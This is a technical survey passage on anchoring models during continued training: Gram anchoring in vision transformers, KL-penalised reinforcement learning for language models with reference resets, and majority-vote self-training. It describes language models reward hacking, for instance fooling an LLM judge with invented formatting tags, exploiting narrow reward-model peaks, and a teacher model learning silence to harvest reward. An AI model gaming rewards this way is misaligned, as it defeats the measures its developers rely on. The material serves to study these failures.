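Other models have this problem too. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that longer training could harm performance on segmentation and similar tasks in all sixteen methods it examined. The paper also introduced a label-free measure of patch quality, and using it to choose which saved version of a model to keep improved segmentation by 3.0% on average. But keeping an early version gives up any improvement in the whole-image features that further training would have brought. *CODI* (2026) suggests that the cause is a few "representative patches" that receive most of the class token's attention, whereas segmentation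 needs every patch to carry meaning.

### The Gram matrix

Siméoni and colleagues noticed that whole-image quality and consistency between patches were relatively independent, which suggested that they could hold patch consistency fixed while whole-image quality continued to improve. Their method, Gram anchoring, compares the student with a saved earlier version of the teacher, called the Gram teacher.

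For each image, the method scales every patch's feature vector to length 1 and calculates the similarity of every pair of patches. The Gram matrix is the table of these similarities, with one row and one column per patch. If X is the matrix whose rows are the scaled feature vectors, the Gram matrix is X·Xᵀ. The loss is

Gram loss = sum over all pairs of patches of (student's similarity − Gram teacher's similarity)²

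A large crop in DINOv3's main training is 256 pixels wide and has 256 patches, which makes 32,640 different pairs.

This example has three patches with two-dimensional features, so each feature vector is an arrow with an angle. In the Gram teacher, the fox's body is at 0 degrees, its ear at 20 and the grass at 90. The similarity of two patches is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which gives 0.94 for body and ear, 0.34 for ear and grass, and 0 for body and grass.

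If further training rotates all three arrows by 50 degrees, every feature changes a lot, but the angles between the arrows stay the same, so the Gram loss is zero. If instead only the grass arrow moves, from 90 degrees to 40, its similarity to the body rises from 0 to 0.77 and its similarity to the ear from 0.34 to 0.94. The squares of these two differences add up to 0.94, and because each pair appears twice in the matrix, the loss is 1.89.

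| Change | Penalty on the features themselves | Gram loss |
|---|---|---|
| All three arrows rotate by 50° | 2.14 | 0 |
| Only the grass rotates, 50° towards the fox | 0.71 | 1.89 |

The middle column shows the squared distance each patch's features moved, summed over the three patches. An anchor that penalised this distance would resist the harmless rotation three times as strongly as the harmful one. *GramLoop* (2026) makes the same distinction between penalising features and penalising their relations. It uses DINOv3's patch similarities to screen proposed changes to a finished model's features.

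Because the coordinates don't matter, the Gram teacher doesn't have to be an earlier version of the student. Two networks trained separately may represent the same photograph with quite different numbers, so comparing those numbers directly would be meaningless. Their Gram matrices can still be compared, because both show which patches are alike.

### An early teacher, introduced late

The Gram loss could start early in training, but Siméoni and colleagues waited until iteration 1,000,000 to save computation. By then the patch features were badly degraded. The researchers added the Gram loss with a weight of 2, kept the DINO and iBOT losses, and used an early version of the averaged teacher as the Gram teacher. Segmentation improved significantly within 10,000 iterations. The iBOT loss also started to fall faster, while the DINO loss hardly changed, which is consistent with the anchor acting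 mainly on the patches.

The early version is the anchor for only a short time. Every 10,000 iterations, up to three times, the researchers replace the Gram teacher with a copy of the current averaged teacher. This resets the reference without changing the student's weights. Using the current teacher at iteration 1,000,000 would have been a bad idea, since they found that a Gram teacher from that late was harmful. After 10,000 iterations of repair, the current teacher is presumably a better reference than the early one, and segmentation performance on the ADE20k benchmark rose noticeably after the replacements.

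In a second variant, the Gram teacher processes each image at twice the normal resolution. The researchers then shrink its feature grid to the student's size, which averages out irregular patches and leaves a smoother map. The table compares the variants. ADE20k results are in mean intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes.

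| Gram teacher's iteration | Its input resolution | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20k segmentation | Depth error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Gram loss | – | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| 200,000 | normal | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| 200,000 | double | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| 100,000 | double | 87.9% | 55.7 | 0.284 |

In total, segmentation improves by 5.4 points and classification drops by 0.2. The higher resolution accounts for 2.1 points of the segmentation gain. The smoothed maps are better than anything the early model produced at normal resolution, so the student is learning something new from them, and this part of the gain isn't really anchoring. Taking the early model from iteration 100,000 or 200,000 made little difference.

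Without the anchor, DINOv3's larger size would have brought little improvement on this task. Its predecessor, DINOv2, has about a sixth as many parameters and scored 49.5 on ADE20k in the same paper's main comparison, less than a point below the unanchored DINOv3.

After the main training, the researchers trained the model for 10,000 more iterations on larger crops of 512 and 768 pixels. They describe the Gram loss as essential here too, because the model performed significantly worse on segmentation and similar tasks without it.

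They didn't need it when they trained five smaller models to match the finished large one. The teacher was frozen during this training, and the patches stayed consistent over more than a million iterations. This suggests that the moving teacher is part of the cause, as it was for the adapting classifiers. However, four of the five students had at most 300 million parameters, and Siméoni and colleagues had seen the degradation only in models larger than that. A frozen teacher also has to be good already, so they couldn't use one to train the largest model.

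### A frozen anchor for tissue slides

Researchers at the cancer-testing company Caris Life Sciences used Gram anchoring to train HERO, a model that describes microscope images of tumour tissue (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026, *HERO*). They trained a network of about 1.1 billion parameters for 450,000 steps on 500 million small images, then added the Gram loss for another 20,000 steps.

Their version has a weaker but steadier anchor. The loss has a weight of 0.1, and the Gram teacher is the averaged teacher from step 200,000, which they never replace. It processes each crop at 448 pixels, twice the student's 224, without the random colour changes applied to the student's crops.

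| Test | Before the Gram stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to differences between hospitals | 0.881 | 0.892 |
| Classification and segmentation, ten tasks | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Predicting gene activity from tissue | 0.414 | 0.404 |

The robustness score is higher when images to which the model gives similar features share their biology and not just the hospital they came from. The effects are small, and one is negative. An anchor on patches should help most with segmentation. One of the two segmentation tasks improved from 0.644 to 0.657, and the other stayed at 0.633.

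Li and colleagues say that this comparison isolates the effect of Gram anchoring, but their table of settings shows two other changes in the second stage. They cut the base learning rate from 0.0002 to 0.00003 and slowed the averaged teacher by raising b from 0.994 to 0.999. A lower learning rate late in training often improves a network by itself. To separate these effects, they would have needed a third model trained for the same 20,000 steps with the new settings but no Gram loss.

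### The anchor's own weaknesses

Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, tested how much the choice of Gram teacher matters. They trained two sizes of vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs (passes through the data), using the DINO and iBOT losses, and added the Gram loss at epoch 260. The first Gram teacher came from epoch 250 of a run with either the same two losses or DINO alone. In both cases, they replaced the Gram teacher with the student's current averaged teacher at epochs 270, 280 and 290.

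They measured two properties, matching and appearance, that segmentation scores may not reflect. To test matching, they cut out a tenth of a photograph, enlarged it, and checked whether each patch's closest match in the full photograph lay in the right region. To test appearance, they checked how well a linear formula could recover a patch's colours, edges and textures from its features.

In the smaller model, ViT-B/16, adding iBOT had badly damaged matching, and the Gram loss repaired some of it:

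| ViT-B/16 | Video tracking score | Patches matched to the right region |
|---|---|---|
| DINO only | 61.8 | about 42% |
| DINO and iBOT | 55.5 | 24.8% |
| With Gram teacher from DINO and iBOT | 57.6 | 30.1% |
| With Gram teacher from DINO only | 61.4 | 40.8% |

The Gram teacher from the DINO-only run recovered nearly all of the loss, although it was used for only ten epochs before the first replacement. Its effect evidently continued after it was replaced.

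In the larger model, ViT-L/16, iBOT had improved matching but made appearance harder to recover. The DINO-only teacher again helped with what iBOT had weakened, improving all six measures of appearance, though none reached the level of the model without iBOT. It also made patch matching, segmentation and object detection worse. The teacher with both losses, by contrast, improved segmentation and detection, reduced the tracking score, and hardly changed the appearance measures.

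Weng and colleagues suggest that the anchor passes on whatever its teacher's similarities preserve, including their flaws. Most of the results fit this, but in the larger model the DINO-only teacher also improved video tracking, which iBOT hadn't harmed. They ran each experiment once, so small differences may be noise.

Their standard anchor was also taken late, at epoch 250, five-sixths of the way through training. In the smaller model, matching had peaked early and then declined, so that anchor had probably lost much of what it was meant to protect. DINOv3's anchor came from a fifth of the way to the point where the Gram loss started. The experiment therefore shows that a poor anchor limits the repair, and it may understate what an early anchor could do.

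Even a perfect reference would leave some things free to drift, because the Gram matrix compares patches only within one image. Training could rotate all the features of one fox photograph by 50 degrees and leave those of another unchanged. The Gram loss would be zero for both, but the two foxes' features would no longer be similar. Only the DINO and iBOT losses discourage this. The matrix also excludes the class token, so the anchor doesn't directly protect whole-image features.

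A shared rotation is harmless only if nothing downstream depends on the old coordinates. Siméoni et al. and Li et al. trained their classifiers and segmentation layers after the features were final, so a rotation did no harm. If the features kept changing under a classifier already in use, as they do in AdaContrast, its class boundaries would no longer line up with the features after a shared rotation, even with a Gram loss of zero.

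## Language-model reinforcement learning held near a reference model

Siméoni and colleagues replaced DINOv3's Gram teacher with a newer copy up to three times. Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning make a similar choice between an old reference and a new one. They penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy from before this training began. The penalty limits how much the model changes in response to a reward that may be wrong.

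### Learning from sampled answers

In reinforcement learning, a language model samples several answers to each prompt, and a scorer gives each answer a reward. The scorer may be a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, a program that checks the result, or another language model acting as a judge. Training then makes answers that scored above their prompt's average more probable and those below it less probable. This comparison with the average comes from GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used training method.

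Reinforcement learning on a language model is a form of self-training even when the reward comes from outside, because the model wrote every answer it trains on. A scorer that overrates bad answers does the same damage as wrong pseudo-labels. A reward model may also make more mistakes as the language model drifts, because it typically learns from answers that the original model wrote. When the language model also supplies the rewards, for example by majority vote among its own answers, neither the answers nor the rewards come from outside.

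### The objective and its optimum

Training tries to maximise

average reward − b × KL(model ‖ reference)

where b sets the strength of the anchor. For one prompt, the divergence is

KL = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

summed over all possible answers y. Here p(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y, and q(y) is the reference's probability for it. The divergence is large when the model often gives answers that the reference rarely gives. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

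*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible p with a Lagrange multiplier m, which keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Writing r(y) for the reward and setting the derivative with respect to each p(y) to zero gives

r(y) − b × (log(p(y)/q(y)) + 1) + m = 0

Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers.

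With the penalty, two answers with the same reward keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. The penalty also preserves variety, because without it a model that always gives the same top-scoring answer gets as much reward as one that varies among several.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as updating a belief. The reference model is the prior belief, the reward is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the updated belief.

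### A fixed reference and a moving one

Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B. The reference model gives A 40% of the time and B 60%. A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0, and b is 0.5. The formula multiplies A's probability by exp(2), or 7.39, and B's by 1. A's new probability is 2.96/(2.96 + 0.6), or 83%.

More training against the same reference won't raise this share, because at 83%, moving a little more probability to A adds exactly as much penalty as reward. At 97%, it would add twice as much penalty as reward.

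If the developer now makes the new model the reference and optimises again, A reaches 97%. A third optimisation takes it to 99.6%.

| Optimisations | Answer A | Answer B | Fixed-reference b with the same optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | – |
| 1 | 83.1% | 16.9% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 2.7% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.167 |

Each optimisation multiplies the odds of A by 7.39, so k optimisations in a row have the same optimum as one with a penalty of b/k. In the Bayesian interpretation, resetting the reference counts the same evidence again as if it were new.

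If A is the correct answer, the model is wrong one time in six with the fixed reference, and the resets remove nearly all of those errors. If the reward is mistaken and A is wrong, the same resets reduce the probability of the correct answer from 60% to 0.4%.

Resets also make the mistake harder to undo. Suppose the developer notices the error and gives the reward to B instead. One optimisation then brings B to 92% with the original reference, but to only 2.7% with the model from the third optimisation as the reference. A developer who resets the reference should therefore keep a copy of the original.

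### NVIDIA's eight runs

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (July 2025) describes reference resets in a long training project. The researchers started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that could already write out its reasoning. They trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, most with answers a program could check. The model usually sampled 16 answers per prompt, and b was only 0.0001. The project took about 16,000 GPU hours.

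The researchers observed that the KL term could come to dominate the loss as training continued, so that each update changed the model less. They responded by replacing the reference with a recent copy of the model and clearing the optimiser's running record of past gradients. This left the model's own weights unchanged, unlike the resets that return a classifier to its source weights. They followed no fixed schedule, intervening mainly when scores on a validation set fell or stopped improving.

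Validation scores began to fall towards the end of the first run. When the researchers extended that run without a reset, the score on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest problems, dropped sharply. For the second run, they reset the reference model and the optimiser but kept the rest of the setup, and the scores continued to improve.

Later runs also changed other things. The third added the instruction-following problems and continued until the model started repeating its answers without ending them. The fourth and fifth penalised answers that didn't end properly. The sixth and seventh doubled the number of samples to 32 and included two more resets. The eighth went back to 16 samples and doubled the maximum text length.

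NVIDIA reports average gains over the starting model of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in following instructions and 54.8% in logic puzzles. The results section gives slightly higher figures for three of these, such as 15.7% for mathematics. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets even when the problem was simple arithmetic.

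These gains can only be attributed to the recipe as a whole. The change from the first run to the second is the best evidence that the resets help, but it was observed only once, and because the reference model was replaced and the optimiser restarted together, their effects can't be separated.

A KL penalty with a small coefficient evidently doesn't always have a small effect on training. With a coefficient of b = 0.0001, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's odds at the exact optimum by e^10,000, a number with more than 4,300 digits, so the reference model has almost no influence on that optimum. If the KL term was slowing the model down, it probably did so by affecting individual updates, not by shifting the optimum.

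Other developers use a moving reference from the start. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) does this while training models to reach correct answers with less written reasoning.

### Is a reference reset just a weaker penalty?

k optimisations with resets have the same optimum as a single optimisation with b/k, so a developer might choose a smaller b instead of resetting. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, February 2026) tested this on summaries of Reddit posts.

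They needed a true reward to compare with the mistaken one, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement. It labelled pairs of summaries, and a second reward model learned from those labels. The language model trained only on the second model's scores. The gold model then judged how often the finished summaries beat reference summaries of the same posts:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
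|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With Pythia 1B, they tried a range of fixed penalties, and none performed as well as the resets. One comparison used b = 0.3 with a reset every 200 steps, and b = 0.06 with a fixed reference. The two settings should reach the same optimum after five optimisations. At about that point, the training reward model gave them similar scores, but the gold scores were much higher with resets.

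They also tried keeping the original reference but decreasing the penalty, lowering b to b/2, b/3 and so on at the steps where the other run would have reset. This did better than a constant penalty but worse than the resets. The result therefore depends on the path training takes toward the optimum, while the formula describes only the optimum.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to how sharply the reward changes around an answer. They argue that false rewards often form narrow peaks, where a small change of wording brings a much higher score. After each reset, the gradient grew and then shrank, and it kept shrinking after the reward had levelled off. As the gradient shrank, the training reward model also became more accurate on the language model's current answers. The next optimisation started from this better region, and the new reference held the model near it, whereas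 a weaker penalty still pulls the model towards the original one.

Their mathematical argument assumes that the true reward changes smoothly and that actions vary continuously, though words do not. They also acknowledge that a flat region can still be wrong.

The advantage of resets didn't carry over to a second task, answering the varied instructions in the AlpacaFarm dataset. The win rates were 16.9% with a fixed reference and 17.4% with resets for the Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 27.6% and 27.1% for the model with 1.5 billion, and 52.8% and 49.2% for the model with 3 billion.

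The researchers also ran the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with three separately trained starting models and reward models. Resets did worse than a fixed reference in two of the three cases and better in the third (42.4% against 38.5%). According to the researchers, resets did best with the most accurate reward model. There are only three cases, but the worked example gives a reason to expect this pattern, because each reset strengthens the effect of the reward, whether the reward is right or wrong.

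Their preferred method penalises large gradients directly and uses no reference model. It scored highest on AlpacaFarm at all three sizes, with 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%. It steers the model towards answers that the reward model probably scores accurately, but doesn't limit how far the model may move from its starting point.

### Training with no penalty at all

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks where a program checks the answer. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 did so, while the Kimi K2 team kept it. The penalty slows training and doesn't always improve the result. Learning to reason at length also requires a model to change a lot from its starting point. A program that checks a sum is harder to exploit than a reward model, so there is less exploitation for the penalty to prevent.

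How much it protects depends strongly on the scorer. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version a program checked the answers. In the other, a small language model judged them, with the correct answer in front of it. Both versions also gave some reward for correct formatting. The table shows accuracy on the test problems:

| Method | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
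|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the program, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and brought no benefit. With the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its ability without the penalty. Models without a penalty learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The researchers used a b of 0.05 here without tuning it for the task. That is 500 times NVIDIA's value, so a weaker penalty might have reduced accuracy less with the program.

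Even a correct reward can lead to uneven learning. Ackermann and colleagues trained a model with no penalty on MATH, a set of harder problems, and grouped the questions by the model's initial accuracy. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest group but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest. These changes are small, but accuracy rose in both groups when the model was trained with the gradient penalty.

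NVIDIA's researchers reply that the case for dropping the penalty often applies to base models, which have had no fine-tuning on worked examples and have to change a great deal. The researchers' own starting model already reasoned coherently, so training could damage more of its existing ability. In their tests without a penalty, the model's choice of words narrowed early in training, which left fewer different answers to compare. A small KL penalty reduced this narrowing. Two methods that need no reference model also reduced it, so preserving variety is not by itself a decisive argument for the anchor.

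Fixed reference models are also used outside reinforcement learning. Du, Kamble and colleagues (2026, *Palmyra x6 Technical Report*) fine-tuned a 744-billion-parameter model on a small set of machine-generated tool-use examples, with a KL penalty for departing from a frozen copy of the original. In preliminary runs they preferred the stronger of two penalties, but they had paired the weaker one with a higher learning rate, so the comparison doesn't show how much the penalty itself mattered.

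### Answers that the reference almost never gives

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on its reward, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero however high its reward. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, count this as an advantage of KL divergence over some other measures of distance.

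Language models normally give every sequence of words some probability, so very small probabilities matter more in practice than zeros. With b = 0.5, a reward of 1 raises a one-in-a-million answer to about seven in a million. To raise it above 50%, a developer would need to lower b to about 0.072, or keep b at 0.5 and optimise seven times, resetting the reference between runs.

Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that training can use the reward of every possible answer. Real training uses only the answers the model samples. At 16 samples per attempt, the model would need about 62,500 attempts at the prompt, on average, to produce a one-in-a-million answer once. If all 16 answers in an attempt fail, none scores above average, so the model learns nothing from the prompt.

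NVIDIA's method skips such prompts. Its model often made no meaningful progress on the harder categories of logic puzzle, which the researchers attribute to missing skills or background knowledge. They suggest adding more fine-tuning data. Replacing the reference model can't supply an answer that the model being trained never samples.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

A small divergence doesn't always mean a small change in reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the training reward into an answer's true value and an error. The result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, so extreme values are rare but not negligible.

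Their construction raises the probability of answers with a reward above some threshold t without changing the relative probabilities of the other answers. In the example below, the model gives these high-reward answers a fraction 10/t of the time, which raises its average reward by at least 10. The last two columns show the KL divergence for two reference models.

| Threshold t | How often the model exceeds it | KL if the reference's chance is 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if the reference's chance is e^−t (light tail) |
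|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the reward distribution has a heavy tail, the model can raise its average reward with almost no penalty by giving ever rarer answers with more extreme rewards. If those rewards are extreme only because of errors, the answers may be worthless, and nearly all the others are no better than before. The average reward is then very high, but the true value has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

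The proof requires a heavy-tailed reward and a light-tailed true value. It also assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it usually does for language models. It shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them.

A reward with a fixed maximum rules out the problem. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the average reward by at most 0.1. Programs that check mathematics and code give such rewards. But capping a reward can introduce other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to avoid huge losses if its reward had a floor.

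They also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if the error and the true value are independent, both have light tails, and the true value has no upper limit. They doubt that independence holds in practice.

They tested two public reward models to find out which case applies. Scores for 16,000 answers from a chat version of Llama 7B followed roughly a bell curve, which has a light tail. Scores for random strings of words and symbols were light-tailed for one reward model and ambiguous for the other. They also searched for the highest-scoring text they could find. Giving that text 1% of the time would move the model a long way from the reference model (13.35 nats) but raise the average reward by only about 0.026. The search covered a tiny part of all possible texts, and other reward models may behave differently.

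Light tails don't make a reward safe, though. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that the true reward falls when training pursues a reward model's score too far. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because the reward model's errors are not independent of the true value, so answers with large errors tend to be bad. The later GSM8K experiment is consistent with this. The judge's score had a fixed maximum, which rules out a heavy tail, yet training on it without a penalty reduced a model's accuracy to 1.9%.

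### A reference that permits too much

The anchor is also only as good as the reference model's behaviour. Cohen and colleagues show why a model kept close to a base language model can fail to behave as people would, even though the base model learns to predict what people write.

Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but a model trained to imitate that person gives it a 1% chance because the training examples didn't rule it out. The imitation is good by the usual measure, with a divergence of only 0.01 nats. A model trained for reward can then match the imitator exactly and take the action 1% of the time without any penalty, even though its divergence from the trusted person is infinite.

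Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator, one that considers every computable explanation of the trusted person's behaviour and gives simpler explanations more weight. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any explanation of the person's behaviour so far, and add a rule that after some event which has never happened, the person will do whatever maximises the reward.
2. The new explanation fits all past behaviour equally well, because the event has never happened.
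3. If describing the event and the reward takes 20 more bits, the new explanation has at least 2^−20 of the weight of the old one, or about one part in a million.
4. When the event happens, the imitator must therefore give reward-maximising behaviour at least about a one-in-a-million chance. A model trained for reward can adopt that behaviour for a one-off cost of at most about 14 nats.

Those 14 nats are the total for the rest of the model's existence, which comes to 0.00014 nats per word over 100,000 words. More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

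The theorem is a reason for concern only if near-maximal reward is undesirable, the model is capable enough to find a way to achieve it, and a simple new event occurs. The theorem is also about an ideal imitator, which no real language model is.

The researchers tested part of the argument on the Mixtral-8x7B base model. One copy played a teacher in conversation with another copy that played a student. The teacher received a higher reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. The researchers limited the teacher's total divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats per conversation, and built the limit into the network so that training couldn't exceed it.

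The teacher learned to stay silent because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so a long mutual silence reliably produced reward. Falling silent used up much of the budget for diverging from the base model in the first few turns. Staying silent then used little more of it, because the base model readily continued the pattern.

A budget of 10 nats lets a model always do something that the reference model would do with a probability of only 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that a teacher repeatedly says nothing to a student in even one of 22,000 real conversations. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's transcripts to those of the model trained with the smaller budget 85% of the time, and to those of the model trained with the larger budget 89% of the time.

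In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent as in shorter ones when the budget was 10 nats and more frequent when it was 20, even though the average divergence per word was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence instead of the average per word.

The experiment shows that a trained model can exploit simple behaviour that its reference permits while diverging little from that reference. It doesn't confirm the theorem's claim that behaviour is simple because it maximises reward, since silence would be simple under any reward. The researchers didn't test reference resets, which would probably make the problem worse. Once the silent model became the reference, silence would no longer count as divergence, and the model could use the full permitted divergence to move further away.

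Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator as the reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible explanation of the trusted person's behavior assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the trained model's divergence from this reference is at least as large as its divergence from the trusted person, so limiting the first also limits the second.

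This strictness would often force the system to stop and ask in unfamiliar situations, where plausible explanations conflict most. Cohen and colleagues also had no practical way to compute such an imitator for a language model, so they couldn't test one.

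## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

For many problems, there are no known correct answers that a program could use to check a language model's work. Several research groups have therefore trained language models on rewards that the models produce themselves. Most often, they sample several answers to the same problem and reward those that match the most common one. The most common answer is used in place of a known correct one, but it changes as the model changes, so it can't serve as an anchor.

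### A vote in place of an answer key

One round of majority-vote training has four steps.

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem. It puts each final answer in a box, so that a program can find it.
2. The program groups the solutions by final answer and takes the commonest answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Each solution with that answer earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
4. Training compares each reward with the average for the problem and updates the model accordingly.

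Suppose a model writes eight solutions to each of two problems:

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 102 | 142 |
| Sampled answers | 102 five times, 92 twice, 112 once | 76 five times, 142 three times |
| Pseudo-label | 102 | 76 |
| Average reward | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Solutions with the majority answer, against the average | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| Other solutions, against the average | −0.625 | −0.625 |

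The two updates are equally strong. They favour the correct answer in problem A and penalise the three correct solutions in problem B.

A vote among a model's solutions can be more accurate than a single solution, as long as the model's errors are scattered across different wrong answers. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over six wrong answers, the right answer wins a vote of 32 solutions more than 95% of the time. If all its errors are the same wrong answer, that answer wins almost 90% of the time.

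### Doubling the score, then losing it

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran this loop on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already had extra training in mathematics. Each update used 16 problems, with 32 solutions per problem. The researchers trained separately on three datasets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 older problems from AIME (an American school competition), and 17,398 competition problems from DAPO. They tested the trained models on newer competition problems.

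The model's peak score was about twice its score before training, whichever set it trained on. With MATH and AIME, the peak matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the true answers, within statistical uncertainty. With DAPO, the score at first rose about as fast as with true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the final score with true answers, and then fell. With true answers, the score kept improving slowly. The model also collapsed when it trained on MATH for more than two passes.

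The fall coincided with a sudden jump in the vote reward and in the model's divergence from its starting point. Afterwards, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This behaviour maximizes the reward, because answers that are always the same always match each other. The KL penalty used in training, with a coefficient of only 0.001, didn't prevent the collapse.

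Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model with 3 billion parameters, failed in a similar way in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026). It improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after about 500 updates as its solutions converged towards a single output.

A model's reasoning can remain correct after its final answers have collapsed. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) prints a solution by a model trained with majority voting. The problem asks for m + n, where m/n is the value of 3 + 1/(3 + 1/(3 + 1/3)) in lowest terms. The model correctly works out 109/33 and adds 109 and 33 to get 142, but then gives its final answer as 0. The vote counts only the final answer, so if all eight solutions end in 0, all eight earn the full reward, even when the right answer appears one line earlier.

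Unanimity also makes the failure hard to reverse. When every solution gets a reward of 1, every reward equals the average, so the update doesn't favour any solution over another. Only the KL penalty still pulls the model back towards the reference model. If one solution in eight gives the right answer, it loses the vote and training makes it rarer.

### Sharpening what the model already favours

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe this process as sharpening, because it concentrates probability on the answer that the model already gives most often. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They start from the KL-penalised optimum described earlier, in which one complete optimisation with penalty strength b multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by e^(1/b). Here the rewarded answer is the majority answer,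 and the next round starts from a model that gives it more often. With b = 1, the correct answers to the two problems above fare as follows:

| Optimisations | Problem A, correct answer | Problem B, correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 81.9% | 18.1% |
| 2 | 92.5% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 97.1% | 2.9% |

He and colleagues state a theorem that the share of the majority answer approaches 100%, provided that the same answer stays the most common and its share rises at every step. But a share that always rises could still level off below 100%, so the increases must also not shrink too quickly. Real training takes only a partial step towards each optimum, so it sharpens the model more slowly than the table suggests.

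Starting each round from the current model amounts to resetting the reference model. A fixed reference would hardly change the optimum with a penalty as small as the one in the DAPO experiment.

The outcome then depends on whether the model is initially more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. He and colleagues extend the argument to other rewards that a model derives from its own probabilities, such as a reward for low entropy. Tent also minimises entropy, but in image classifiers.

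They tested the account by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one problem at a time, with an entropy reward. In 22 cases, the model's most probable answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Sharpening on one problem can still help with another. In a second test, researchers trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-rewarded solution was mostly wrong. On two problems outside the training set, its answers changed from wrong to right. A general increase in the model's confidence has mixed effects because that confidence may be justified on some problems but not others.

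### How the runs end

When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on about 17,000 DAPO problems, rewarding it for matching its own majority answer at first worked as well as or better than rewarding it for matching the true answer. The majority-vote reward then kept rising while accuracy fell. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of solutions per problem and the KL penalty, and tested five kinds of reward derived from the model itself. Nearly every run eventually got worse. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the problems.

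The five rewards failed in different ways. Models trained with majority voting declined slowly, as did those trained with self-certainty, which rewards next-word probabilities that are far from uniform. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution produced very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. The two entropy rewards were averaged over the words in an answer, so the model could raise them by adding repeated, easily predicted text.

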